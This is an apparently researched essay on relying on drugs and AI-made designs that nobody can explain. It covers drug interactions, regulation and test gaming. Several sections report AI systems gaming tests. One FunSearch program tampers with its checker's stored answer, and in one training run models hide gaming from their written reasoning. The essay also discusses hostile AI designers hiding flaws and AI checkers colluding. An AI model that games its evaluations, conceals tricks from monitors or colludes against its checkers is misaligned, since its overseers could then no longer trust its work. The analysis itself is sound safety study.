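Pharmacologists can avoid testing every pair of drugs because they know a good deal about how the body gets rid of them. The liver and gut break down many drugs with the same few enzymes (proteins that speed up chemical reactions). If one drug makes the body produce more of an enzyme, other drugs that the enzyme breaks down will disappear faster and may stop working.

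Modafinil, sold as Provigil, keeps people awake, and Zittrain uses it as an example because its label lists the mechanism as unknown. Tests on human liver cells found that it raised the activity of two closely related enzymes, CYP3A4 and CYP3A5. These enzymes help to break down both ethinyl estradiol, a hormone in contraceptive pills, and triazolam, a sleeping pill, so researchers had reason to expect that modafinil would lower the levels of both. *Effect of modafinil on the pharmacokinetics of ethinyl estradiol and triazolam* (2002) reports a trial in 41 women on the contraceptive pill, some of whom took modafinil for four weeks while the others took a placebo. Modafinil greatly reduced the amount of triazolam in the blood. It reduced the contraceptive hormone much less, apparently because it raises enzyme activity more in the gut than in the liver. The laboratory results were right that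 both drugs would be affected, but researchers needed a trial to find out how much.

Teva's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* tells women to use another or an additional method of contraception during modafinil treatment and for a month afterwards. It also warns that modafinil may lower levels of cyclosporine, which prevents the body from rejecting a transplanted organ. Knowing the enzyme involved also helps researchers predict interactions with drugs that nobody has tried with modafinil. *Optimized Cocktail Phenotyping Study Protocol Using Physiological Based Pharmacokinetic Modeling* extends the warning to several cancer drugs, including erlotinib and sunitinib, which modafinil could make less effective. This would matter if doctors gave modafinil to cancer patients for tiredness from chemotherapy.

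The enzyme explanation also fits what happens in ordinary use. Sunaga, Cicali and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of contraceptive failures associated with CYP3A4-inducing drug-drug interactions*, analysed 14,504 reports to the FDA about products containing levonorgestrel, another contraceptive hormone. If the woman was also taking a drug that raises CYP3A4 activity, the odds that a report involved an unintended pregnancy were 4.2 times higher for pills and 8.0 times higher for implants. They were no higher for intrauterine devices, which release the hormone directly into the womb and so depend much less on its level in the blood. Such reports can't show how often contraception fails, but the differences between products are what we would expect if the enzyme is responsible.

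Suppose that twenty enzymes and transporters (proteins that carry drugs into and out of cells) account for most interactions of this kind. Testing 1,578 drugs against all twenty takes 31,560 laboratory tests, about a fortieth of the number of drug pairs, and a new drug needs only twenty. The FDA's *M12 Drug Interaction Studies* (2024) recommends something like this. Companies work in steps, using laboratory tests on enzymes and transporters to inform any trials in people. FDA slides describe trials with standard "index" drugs, which show how large an interaction could get and let researchers extrapolate to other combinations.

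None of this required anyone to know how modafinil keeps people awake. Aronson and colleagues point out that most side effects come from a drug acting on targets other than the one that produces its benefit. An AI-designed drug whose benefit nobody can explain can go through the same enzyme tests as any other drug, so this part of the debt is fairly easy to clear.

The FDA's guidance doesn't cover interactions in which two drugs' effects add up or cancel out. Finding those in advance requires some knowledge of what each drug does to the body.

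### Have aspirin and modafinil served well?

One can object that Zittrain's own examples turned out fine, so the debt seems to have been worth taking on. People took aspirin for most of a century before anyone explained how it worked, and modafinil has been on the US market since 1998.

Aspirin and ibuprofen did have a hidden drawback when taken together. Low-dose aspirin protects against heart attacks by permanently disabling an enzyme called COX-1 in platelets, the cell fragments that form blood clots. Ibuprofen blocks the same enzyme temporarily. According to the Johns Hopkins Arthritis Center, both drugs bind to the same part of the enzyme, so researchers wondered whether ibuprofen could keep aspirin out. Catella-Lawson and colleagues tested this by giving volunteers both drugs for six days (*Cyclooxygenase inhibitors and the antiplatelet effects of aspirin*, 2001). Aspirin worked normally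 on the platelets when people took it two hours before a single daily dose of ibuprofen. Taking ibuprofen first, or three times a day, blocked aspirin's effect.

The trial measured platelets, not heart attacks, so it doesn't show how many people lost their protection. But some patients with both arthritis and heart disease had presumably been taking the two drugs together for years. When one of them had a heart attack, doctors would have had no particular reason to suspect the ibuprofen. Researchers looked for the problem because they knew about the enzyme, which this time was the one behind aspirin's benefit.

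Modafinil's most serious known harm, a rare but life-threatening skin reaction, is hard to blame on intellectual debt. Teva knows of nothing that predicts who will develop it. In trials with children, for whom the drug is not approved, 13 of the 1,585 taking modafinil stopped because of a rash, compared with none of the 380 on placebo. The reaction most likely has little to do with wakefulness, so learning how modafinil keeps people awake would probably not help predict it.

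I don't think the good record of these two drugs is much evidence for or against Zittrain's view. They are still on sale because they have worked well, and a drug that had been withdrawn would not be cited as a success of trial and error. His claim is also about what happens as unexplained things accumulate, which the history of two drugs can't settle.

### A public balance sheet

Zittrain's main proposal is a "balance sheet", a public record of where people rely on answers that nobody can explain. Researchers could use it to decide what to explain first. He sees a need for this with software that makes health predictions, but not with software that invents pizza toppings.

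Zittrain also suggests escrow, because much of the information is now secret. Once a product is widely enough used, its maker would deposit copies of the data and algorithms behind it where academics can study them. He compares this with patents, which inventors get in exchange for publishing how their inventions work, and with the renovation plans that city building departments keep open to the public.

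For drugs, a partial record of this debt already exists. US labels have a section on the mechanism of action, and Santos and colleagues combined these with the scientific literature, leaving the target blank where they found nothing conclusive. Their work also shows how hard it is to keep such a record accurate. The label of dronedarone, a drug for irregular heartbeat, lists its mechanism as unknown. One database linked it to 18 proteins and marked the role of every one as uncertain, while another listed a single potassium channel. Several years before, a study had identified the channels through which the drug probably slows the heart, but in January 2016 none of the databases that Santos and colleagues checked included them, so the drug still looked less well explained than it was.

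A plain list would also leave out what depends on each unexplained answer. In *Managing Verification Debt*, Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) propose a map for research projects that use AI. It records who or what proposed each claim, who checked it and which other claims rest on it, so that a correction reaches everything downstream. They are concerned with claims that nobody has checked yet, which is a different problem, since a drug can pass excellent trials and remain unexplained. But the design would suit Zittrain's purpose. They accept that researchers can never verify everything, and ask only that someone settle the open questions, or knowingly accept the risk, before making a decision that depends on them. On this approach, an unexplained cement might need little attention in garden walls but a great deal before an engineer uses it in a bridge.

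It's also unclear what the balance sheet should count. For software, *Epistemological Debt* (2026) proposes measuring the share of a system's behaviour that no current maintainer has a theory of. One could try the same with a radio chip by asking how much of the layout an engineer can explain. The share can't be calculated for a drug, because nobody has a complete list of what it does in the body. The paper also draws on the computer scientist Peter Naur, who argued that a program dies when the team that understands it breaks up. Because explanations can be lost, someone would have to keep the balance sheet up to date even for things that people once understood.

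Escrow seems better suited to software than to artifacts, because chemists can buy a drug and analyse it, whereas outsiders can't study a hidden algorithm. For an AI-designed drug, it would be more useful to deposit the full trial data, the score that the search optimised and the similar molecules that failed. Comparing a molecule that works with a similar one that doesn't is a good way to find out which part of it matters.

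### No release without an explanation

A stricter rule would forbid the wide release of anything that nobody can explain. Hardly anyone seems to defend this, and Zittrain and Jeannot both stop well short of it. The best argument for it is probably that a company has a strong reason to pay for an explanation if it can't sell the product without one, and much less reason once the product is selling.

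It is hard to decide what counts as an explanation. *E-Synthesis*, which is about judging whether a drug caused a harm, notes that studies rarely establish a complete mechanism and that knowledge usually arrives in pieces. If regulators demanded every step of the mechanism, they would block most new drugs, including many that save lives. But if they accepted any plausible account, companies could satisfy them with one that was wrong, as the surgeons' rationale for radical mastectomy was.

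Philosophers of medicine come closest to defending this view. Federica Russo and Jon Williamson hold that establishing a cause in medicine requires evidence of a mechanism as well as evidence that the treatment makes a difference. *The failure of drug repurposing for COVID-19* applies similar reasoning to the pandemic, and attributes the failure partly to researchers testing too many ideas with weak evidence of mechanism.

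A made-up example shows why that could happen. Suppose researchers try 1,000 existing drugs against a new disease and ten of them work. If their trials detect eight of those ten and wrongly show a benefit for one in forty of the rest, they get eight real successes and about 25 false ones. Evidence of mechanism would help by removing poor candidates at the start. A second trial of the 33 apparent successes would also help, leaving about six real ones and probably no more than one false one. In this case, repeating the test provides much of the benefit that an explanation would.

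Williamson is also one of Aronson's co-authors, and their proposal is much milder than a ban. They want approval committees to receive a systematic analysis of the evidence about mechanisms alongside the trial results. They treat lithium as having a target that must exist even though nobody has confirmed it, and they say that a large, perfectly run trial would itself be very strong evidence that some mechanism is at work.

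Their quetiapine example shows what a committee could gain. Quetiapine, a schizophrenia drug, was also tested for depression using a standard scale that adds up scores for different symptoms, including poor sleep. Between 25% and 40% of patients on quetiapine reported sleepiness or sedation, against 6% on placebo, and in the two trials that published separate scores for each symptom, the drug's largest effect by far was on sleep. It also seemed to work within the first week, sooner than one would expect from an antidepressant. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from patients sleeping better, which the total score alone would not have revealed. People could notice this without a full explanation of quetiapine because they knew it causes sleepiness.

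## The view that AI-made designs need stricter checks

Quetiapine causes sleepiness, which may have improved its results on the depression scale, but nobody chose the drug for that reason. If a computer had instead searched a million molecules for the best predicted score on the same scale, sedatives would probably have come near the top. This is *test gaming*, in which a design scores well because of a flaw in the test instead of by doing the intended job, even if nobody meant it to.

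Some people think test gaming makes the record of past drugs a poor guide to AI-made designs. Lithium, for instance, didn't come from a search through millions of compounds for the one most likely to pass its trials. Some also worry that a capable AI system could deliberately put a flaw in a design. There is plenty of evidence of test gaming, but the concern about deliberate flaws in AI-made drugs or materials so far rests mostly on argument.

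### Thompson's circuit

One of the clearest examples of what an automatic search can do predates modern AI. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson describes letting a computer design a circuit without requiring it to follow engineers' design rules. The search could use a corner of 100 cells on a field-programmable gate array, a chip that software can rewire. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 for the other.

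Telling the tones apart is easy with a clock to time the waves, but Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, while one wave of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, so the cells had to measure intervals about a hundred thousand times longer than their reaction time. Many people thought this was impossible.

The settings of all 100 cells fit into a string of 1,800 bits, and Thompson started with 50 random strings. The computer loaded each one onto the real chip, played ten half-second bursts of two tones in random order, and scored the string by the difference between the chip's average output voltages for the two tones. The best string went into the next generation unchanged. The other 49 were mixtures of high scorers with a few random changes. The search ran unattended for two to three weeks, covering 5,000 generations, or 250,000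 tests.

None of the original random circuits could do the task at all. By generation 2,800 the output was right apart from rapid glitches on one tone, and by about generation 4,100 the last stray pulses were gone. The final circuit was perfect as far as Thompson could see on an oscilloscope.

Thompson then froze cells one at a time to find out which ones mattered. Only 32 did, and some of those had no connection through which they could affect the output. Freezing one of these badly disrupted the circuit, though an engineer reading the wiring diagram would have deleted it. Thompson suspected that these cells influenced their neighbours through the chip's power supply or electromagnetic effects, neither of which appears in a wiring diagram.

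The circuit worked perfectly only over the 10 °C range it was exposed to during the search. When Thompson heated the chip, the output for the fast tone began to falter at 43 °C, and when he cooled it, the output for the slow tone began to falter at 23.5 °C. He also moved the design to a different corner of the same chip, where its score fell by about 7%. Another circuit from the final generation came within 0.1% of a perfect score in the new position, and 100 more generations of the search restored perfect performance.

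This circuit really did tell the tones apart, so it wasn't gaming its test. But the scoring didn't reward working on another chip or in a colder room, so the search didn't weed out designs that depended on the physical peculiarities of one chip. Thompson had run into test gaming earlier in the project, when useless circuits that passed their input straight to their output could score points because of a quirk in the measuring equipment. The search got stuck on these circuits until he changed the scoring to give them zero.

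To fix the narrow range, he proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that only a circuit that worked in all these conditions would score well. The chips could run in parallel, so this would not slow the search. He didn't promise success, since nobody can test every combination of conditions, but wider testing takes much less work than explaining the circuit.

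### What the later analysis could and couldn't explain

Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell later tried to explain the circuit. They found that whenever the input voltage went high, all the loops in the circuit shut down within 20 nanoseconds and stayed inactive until the input dropped again. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the drop, the output correctly reflected how long the input had been high, even though nothing had seemed to be happening in the circuit during that time.

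They measured power consumption and looked for pulses too brief for ordinary probes, and found no activity. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced the behaviour. Their best guess was that some unidentified part of the chip slowly gained or lost charge during the pulse, but they couldn't confirm it. They did work out how the rest of the circuit turned this tiny effect into a clean output, and why the unconnected cells mattered. Those cells lay next to signal paths where timing was critical, and probably changed the delays slightly.

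The analysis was still useful. Some circuits run normally for a long time and then abruptly change their behaviour because of their own internal dynamics, and a search that tests each candidate for five seconds can't detect this. Thompson and Layzell knew that their circuit returned to a fixed state every time the input went high, thousands of times a second, so it couldn't gradually drift over weeks. They therefore judged such a change highly unlikely. The analysis didn't rule out ageing of the silicon, and the circuit still performed worse on a second chip that was supposed to be identical.

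A regulator or a buyer could ask for this kind of partial explanation. They could find out now whether a design might suddenly start behaving differently, even though it may be years before anyone can explain how it works. Engineers could presumably ask similar questions about the Princeton radio chips.

### How an excellent test can pass mostly bad designs

Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000,000 designs, of which 100 are good. An excellent test passes 99% of the good designs and only 0.1% of the bad ones. About 1,000 bad designs will pass along with 99 good ones, so only about 9% of the designs that pass will be good.

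Now suppose a team of chemists runs the same test on 1,000 designs, again including 100 good ones. As before, 99 good designs pass, but this time only about one bad one does, so 99% of the passes are good. The test has a fine record with the chemists because they filtered out most of the bad ideas before testing. That record is very weak evidence of how the test will do with a million candidates.

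A second test with the same error rates passes 98 of the AI's 99 good designs and about one of the 1,000 bad ones, so 99% of the designs that pass both tests are good. The case for testing twice, here and in the earlier example of 1,000 existing drugs, assumes that the two tests' errors are independent, meaning that a bad design that passed the first test is no more likely than any other bad design to pass the second.

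Test gaming breaks that assumption. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 bad designs passed the first test by exploiting a weakness that the second test shares. Then about 100 bad designs pass the second test along with the 98 good ones, so about half of the designs that pass are bad. If all 1,000 exploited a shared weakness, the second test would catch none of them, and neither would a third or fourth test of the same kind.

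Real searches usually rank designs and keep the best instead of taking everything that passes. Whether this makes things worse depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose a design's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. On average, half of a high scorer's lead over the average design is then luck. Measured in units of that spread, the best of ten designs scores about 2.2 above average, but its true quality is only about 1.1 above average. For the best of a million, the figures are about 6.9 and 3.4. The bigger search exaggerates quality more but also finds a much better design, which favors the view that passing tests is enough.

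Picking the highest-scoring design goes wrong if a few designs can exploit a flaw in the test that adds, say, 20 units to their scores. Suppose one design in 100,000 does. A search through ten designs will almost certainly not include one, but a search through a million will include about ten, and one of them will score highest.

None of this depends on the designer being an AI system. A search like the one behind the USC chips can exploit a flaw in its simulator as readily as a neural network can. Zasocitinib, by contrast, came out of a much smaller search and was then tested on whether it cleared patients' skin. An AI model may even help by proposing a higher share of good designs. For a regulator looking for signs of test gaming, the number of candidates a search scored and how closely that score resembles the final test would be more informative than whether anyone used AI.

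For drugs, the risk arises mostly before the trials. Nobody can run a million randomized trials, so a search has to optimise a laboratory result or a computer's prediction. A molecule that does well only on the laboratory test will usually fail in patients, and the company loses its money. The danger comes when a trial measures nearly the same thing as the search did, for example by using a depression scale that counts better sleep as improvement. A trial that counts deaths shares few weaknesses with a computer's prediction.

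### Test gaming in practice

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases in which automatic searches and AI systems surprised the people running them. Most involve games and software, but a few involve physical things.

Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search to find a circuit that would produce a steady 25 kHz signal. They deliberately left out capacitors, which normally set the frequency of such a circuit, to see what the search would find without them. The search scored each circuit on whether it produced a signal, how close the signal was to the right frequency and how steady it was, using a two-millisecond sample of the output. One circuit earned a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed its frequency jumping about. The circuit was a radio receiver that used the metal tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplified signals from computers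 elsewhere in the laboratory. Those signals were steady enough over two milliseconds to score well. With the computers switched off, the circuit would presumably have had little to amplify.

In another case, researchers trained a neural network to control a tokamak, a fusion research machine that uses magnetic coils to hold extremely hot gas in place. The network held the gas stable for two seconds, which physicists at the Swiss Plasma Center had doubted it could do, but it used coils meant for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists asked the team never to run that controller again, and the team successfully retrained the network without those coils. Nobody had thought to include strain in the score used to train the network, and the physicists caught the problem because they knew how the machine worked. Similarly, if a drug nobody understands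 is straining the liver, someone has to think of testing the liver to find out.

The collection also contains some evidence that stronger searches find flaws that weaker ones missed. In the computer game NetHack, researchers used a test in which a program had to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down a dungeon. Their program passed the test 40% of the time, an unprecedented rate. It did this by staying on the first level and eating a mould that causes hallucinations, which made nearby monsters randomly look like other creatures, including the Oracle. The test checked only whether something that looked like the Oracle stood next to the player. Programs that earlier researchers had tried on the same test never found this trick. A test can therefore appear reliable only because no earlier designer was good enough to find its flaw.

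A check can also fail because it is not independent of the system it checks. One team built a search for prompts that would make a chatbot give unsafe answers, and used a second AI model to judge whether the answers were unsafe. The search found strange text unlike anything in either model's training data. This text confused both the chatbot and the judge, which labelled safe answers as unsafe, so the collection filled up with useless prompts. Similarly, if one neural network proposes molecules and another, trained on much the same published data, predicts which are toxic, both may be wrong about the same unusual molecules.

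Dharna and colleagues picked these cases because they were surprising, so the collection can't show how often test gaming happens. It also leaves out every case that nobody noticed. It does show how people noticed the others. Bird and Layzell looked at the signal on an oscilloscope instead of trusting the score, and other researchers watched recordings of what their programs were doing. An explanation can serve the same purpose because it is a different kind of check, so a flawed design that passes the test is less likely to pass both.

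Evidence from October 2026 suggests that people running a search should be careful about relying on an AI designer's own notes to reveal gaming. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyzes a small training run, separate from any product, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, signs of test gaming in the solutions rose by 26%, while words about it in the reasoning fell by 61%. The share of gamed solutions that came with no mention of the trick rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% is a fair measure of how much gaming increased, the number of unmentioned cases roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of the tricks stayed about as frequent as before.

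This was a mistake in a small run, and *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that the finished product tried to game its grading only in rare cases during training. Other companies seem to be making progress too. The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, according to a report covered in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026). Lower rates help a great deal when a person asks a model for one design and uses it, but less when a company asks for a million and keeps the highest scorer. If only one attempt in 10,000 games the test, that is still 100 attempts, and if gaming scores higher than honest work, those 100 will be at the top of the list.

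### Checking a design from an AI that might be hostile

Thompson's search selected only for a higher score. A more capable AI system might have aims that conflict with those of its users, and might know which tests its design will face. That would weaken the statistical basis for testing. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers a particular harm, researchers can be about 95% confident that the harm affects fewer than one in 1,000 people like them. This inference assumes that the drug wasn't designed to hide the harm from the trial. A hostile designer could choose a flaw because the trial would miss it, and the result would then be much weaker evidence about everyone else.

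Human designers can be dishonest too, and drug regulators don't just take a company's word for its results. But a company that hides a side effect usually found it by accident. It would struggle to design a molecule to be harmful in one situation and harmless in all others, because human chemists can't predict molecules' effects well enough. The worry is about AI systems that can predict those effects well enough to design such a molecule.

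Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who expects very capable AI to kill everyone by default, made the best-known case that checking would fail. In *AGI ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) argues that people can't foresee everything a smarter AI's outputs will do, because the AI will consider options that they don't and because the outputs matter only through their effects on a world that nobody fully understands. If people could work out all the effects of a plan before carrying it out, he argues, the AI that wrote it must be weaker than they are in that field. On this view, people can't fully check the work of any AI system worth using.

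*AGI Ruin* gives the example of an air conditioner. Someone in the thirteenth century could study a correct drawing of one and still not see why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on physics that nobody knew at the time. They could confirm that the machine worked by running it and feeling the cold air, but it would be much harder for them to find out whether the gas in the pipes was poisonous.

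Yudkowsky was writing about "pivotal" outputs, meaning plans drastic enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI, and he assumes that the first serious mistake is fatal. By contrast, a company can give a psoriasis pill to 30 people, then 300, then 3,000, and stop if anything goes wrong. The real artifact closest to his case would be one that people couldn't withdraw once it was in use, such as an engineered organism that spreads by itself.

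Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied two weeks later in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He calls the claim that people couldn't verify such outputs "probably wrong and clearly overconfident", because in practical research and development, checking a solution is nearly always much easier than finding one. He also agrees that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately taking power from humanity. But the post mostly lists positions without supporting arguments, and Christiano adds that his own plans for making AI safe don't depend on his view about verification.

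Mathematics has good examples of the gap he describes. One old problem asks for the largest set of points in a many-dimensional grid, with three positions along each dimension, such that no three points lie on a line. Finding large sets is very hard, but checking one is easy because any two points determine the only third point that could complete their line. For a set of 500 points, a computer goes through 124,750 pairs and confirms each time that the third point is not in the set. Google DeepMind's FunSearch, which had a language model write programs for building such sets, produced the largest improvement on part of this problem in 20 years.

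Yet FunSearch also shows how checking can fail even when the mathematics is simple. Dharna and colleagues quote one of its developers, Alex Novikov, on how its programs gamed their evaluation. One found the correct answer in the computer's memory and changed it to make it easier to match. The checking rule was sound, but the program could tamper with the checker because both ran on the same machine. This suggests keeping a design as separate as possible from the people or software judging it.

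Later replies have questioned Christiano's premise. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, another researcher guesses that the two of them differ mainly on how easy it is to check solutions, and that most of their other disagreements follow from this. One reason to doubt the premise is that people who design something can stick to methods they understand, while people who check a stranger's design have to work with whatever methods it uses. Programmers often find it easier to write code than to verify someone else's. A checker can reject any design that is too strange to follow, losing only that design, but this fails when a strange design looks familiar.

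The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of checking. It is usually easy to confirm that a design does its job, such as a radio chip amplifying a signal, but much harder to confirm that it does nothing harmful in any situation, including those nobody has thought of. Christiano's rule of thumb fits the first kind of checking well, but nearly all the disagreement about AI-made drugs and materials concerns the second. Engineers' experience is less reassuring there, because most of it comes from designs that nobody was trying to sabotage.

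Other AI systems could help check designs, and Christiano expects AI to become useful at spotting problems in proposals well before it is catastrophically dangerous. Yudkowsky doubts that this would last, since sufficiently capable systems might cooperate with one another instead of with people. The checkers would then share a weakness, as in the arithmetic above, but deliberately, and adding more of them wouldn't help. If a simple program verifies every step of a formal proof, people don't have to trust the designer. But the proof requires an exact statement of what the design must never do, and nobody can yet write one for a drug.

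Another option is to restrict the search. Engineers keep circuits understandable by dividing them into parts and limiting how the parts affect each other, and a search could be made to follow the same rules. Thompson deliberately left these rules out and thought this was why his circuit could be so small, so understandable designs may perform worse. But results from FunSearch suggest the loss in performance isn't always large. Because it produced readable programs instead of lists of points, the researchers noticed a symmetry in some of the best ones, limited the search to sets with that symmetry, and quickly found much larger sets.

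## Are drugs with unknown mechanisms less safe?

London doubts that an explanation adds much to a good trial, while Zittrain and people who want stricter checks think it can catch problems that trials miss. They would disagree less if it were clear whether unexplained drugs do more harm than others. Doctors have always prescribed such drugs, so there is plenty of experience to draw on, but it is hard to interpret, partly because researchers don't agree on which drugs are unexplained.

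### What US law requires

Until 1938, a company could sell a medicine in the United States without showing the government anything first. *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006) traces the change to Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine sold by a Tennessee firm that contained a poisonous relative of antifreeze and killed 107 people. Congress then required companies to show that a drug was safe before selling it. The FDA explains that the law still had a serious gap, because a company could start selling a drug if the agency didn't object within 60 days. In October 1962, after the sleeping pill thalidomide had harmed thousands of babies in Europe, Congress also required companies to prove with well-controlled studies that their drugs worked, and to wait for approval before selling them.

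The current statute, published on govinfo, lists seven grounds for refusing a drug, and an unknown mechanism is not one of them. Three are about safety: the company didn't test the drug adequately, the tests didn't show that it is safe, or there is too little information to tell. The FDA must also refuse a drug if there is no "substantial evidence" that it works, or if its manufacturing, patent information or labelling is inadequate.

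Regulators can also act on a harm that nobody can explain. The FDA can withdraw a drug because experience shows that it is unsafe. For older drugs, *Specific requirements on content and format of labeling* in the eCFR requires companies to add a warning as soon as there is reasonable evidence linking a drug to a serious hazard, even if nobody has proved that the drug is the cause.

*Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)* notes that a company may be able to shorten or skip phase 2 trials if it understands a drug's mechanism well. But it also gives the example of metformin, a diabetes drug that entered clinical trials in the 1980s although its mechanism is still unclear. The FDA has proposed a "plausible mechanism" pathway for some treatments of very rare diseases, which would give explanations more weight.

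Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), a drug's label must summarise what is known about its mechanism, from the molecule the drug binds to up to the whole body, and must state when the mechanism is unknown. The FDA's *Clinical Pharmacology Section of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug and Biological Products* (2016) adds that companies must keep speculative claims about untested mechanisms off the label.

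Knowing how a drug works can improve safety in one part of its label, the section on pregnancy. Trials usually leave out pregnant women, so doctors often have little human evidence about what a drug does to a fetus. If a drug has a well-understood mechanism that might cause harm, the company has to explain the risk. A company that doesn't know how its drug works can only warn on the basis of animal studies or harm that has already happened. The less understood drug may then carry fewer warnings, which a hurried doctor could easily mistake for a sign that it is safer.

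### How many approved drugs are unexplained?

Estimates of the share of approved drugs with unknown mechanisms range from nearly 20% to less than 1%. *Identifying mechanism-of-action targets for drugs and probes* (Gregori-Puigjané, Setola and colleagues, 2012) started from two earlier reviews. One found that 7% of approved drugs had no known target. The other matched only about 82% of drugs to the proteins through which they work, leaving up to 18% without a well-defined mechanism.

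Filling these gaps proved easier than the team had expected. They took 1,382 approved drugs from DrugBank, a public database, which listed no main target for 127 of them. They set aside 49, including skin treatments, diagnostic agents and drugs that don't act on a protein, which left 78. A computer program then compared the structure of each remaining drug with chemicals known to bind to each of more than 2,500 targets. If a drug closely resembled the chemicals that bind to one protein, the researchers treated that protein as a likely target and searched the literature for confirmation.

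This search left 19 drugs without a sensible target, and an update to DrugBank reduced the number to 13. Explanations for most of the others had already been published but were missing from the database. The same happened with a longer list of drugs approved around the world, where the number without a known protein target fell from 352 to about 40.

Other counts fall in between. Santos and colleagues listed 1,669 drugs and found targets for 1,578, leaving 91, or about 5%. *Comparison of FDA Approved Kinase Targets to Clinical Trial Ones* identified a main target for 1,521 of 1,767 drugs, leaving 246, or 14%. The differences probably come more from how researchers count than from the drugs. Some include antibodies and other large molecules, some accept targets that aren't proteins, and some search the literature harder. When the evidence conflicted, Santos and colleagues picked the most plausible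 target, while a stricter team might have left the entry blank.

Even a drug with a listed target may not be understood, because the listed target can be wrong. The accepted targets of benzquinamide, a drug for nausea, were histamine and muscarinic receptors. Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues found no direct evidence for either, only repeated assertion. When they tested the drug in the laboratory, it had almost no effect on those receptors, but it did bind to dopamine receptors, an established target for drugs against vomiting.

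These counts also cover only whether anyone knows what a drug acts on. The number of drugs for which nobody knows why acting on that target helps the patient must be considerably larger.

Researchers find many drugs before they know how they work, because of the methods they use. In *How were new medicines discovered?* (2011), Swinney and Anthony examined the 259 drugs that the FDA approved between 1999 and 2008. Seventy-five were the first to work in a new way, and 50 of these were small molecules, which are usually taken as pills. Researchers discovered 28 of the 50 by *phenotypic screening*, in which they test compounds on cells or animals and keep those that produce the change they want. They found only 17 by choosing a target first and looking for something that acts on it, although drug companies were concentrating on that approach at the time. This suggests that starting without an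 explanation is a reasonable way to find a drug, but a count of successes can't show which method fails more often.

The searches that found halicin and abaucin were of the same kind, since the researchers trained their models on whether bacteria stopped growing, not on activity against a particular target. Drugs found this way can still be explained later. Swinney and Anthony describe all 75 drugs as having new molecular mechanisms, so somebody had presumably worked out at least the first step of how most of them act.

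### Lithium and general anaesthetics

Doctors use lithium and general anaesthetics every day, although both are dangerous and nobody fully understands how they work. Their histories show how people can make a drug safer without that understanding.

The Australian psychiatrist John Cade reported in 1949 that lithium calmed patients with mania. In the same year, several Americans died after using lithium chloride as a substitute for table salt. Lithium becomes poisonous at only two or three times the blood level that helps patients, and people using it as salt did not know what level they had reached. Doctors now test patients' blood regularly and adjust the dose to keep the level within a narrow range. They also test the kidneys and thyroid, which lithium can damage over the years.

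The kidneys remove lithium from the blood, so dehydration, kidney disease and some common painkillers and blood-pressure pills can raise it to dangerous levels. Doctors can manage these risks without knowing why lithium prevents mania.

Anaesthetists also use drugs that are only partly understood. Researchers have identified several proteins that anaesthetics act on, but still disagree about how this makes patients unconscious. The drugs can stop a patient's breathing within minutes, so anaesthetists monitor oxygen, carbon dioxide, pulse and blood pressure throughout an operation and take over the breathing when necessary. Deaths from anaesthesia became much rarer over the second half of the twentieth century, even though researchers still could not explain how the drugs cause unconsciousness.

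It is less clear how far the death rate fell and why. A patient who dies during an operation may have died from the anaesthetic, the surgery or the illness, and studies that attribute deaths differently report very different rates. Better monitors also came into use at about the same time as better training, newer drugs and safer equipment. Randomized trials of the fingertip oxygen monitor haven't shown that it saves lives, perhaps because deaths from anaesthesia are now too rare for a trial to detect a difference.

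Both examples have a selection problem similar to that of aspirin and modafinil, because doctors would have abandoned these drugs if they hadn't found a way to control the harm. They could control it because the main dangers have early signs. Lithium in the blood rises before the patient is badly poisoned, and oxygen falls before the patient dies. Careful monitoring would not have protected patients from an unexplained drug that did harm without such signs.

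### Heart drugs that did what they were meant to do

The drugs in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) harmed patients without obvious signs, even though doctors thought they understood the drugs well. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. Encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats by blocking channels that carry sodium into heart cells, which slows the electrical signal that makes the heart contract. The drugs therefore seemed likely to save lives.

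Twenty-seven clinics began enrolling patients in June 1987. According to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010), the patients had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour, with few or no symptoms. The researchers first gave them the drugs openly to see who responded. Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, records that the drugs suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 patients, and the researchers randomly assigned only these patients to a drug or a placebo.

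The researchers stopped giving encainide and flecainide in April 1989 because too many patients were dying. After a year, 90% of patients on the drugs were alive, compared with 95% on placebo. In the final count, after an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 people treated. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

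The trial continued with a third drug, moricizine. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) explains that the researchers changed the enrolment rules to select patients who were more likely to have serious heart rhythm problems, and so perhaps more likely to benefit. They stopped this part in August 1991, also because of excess deaths.

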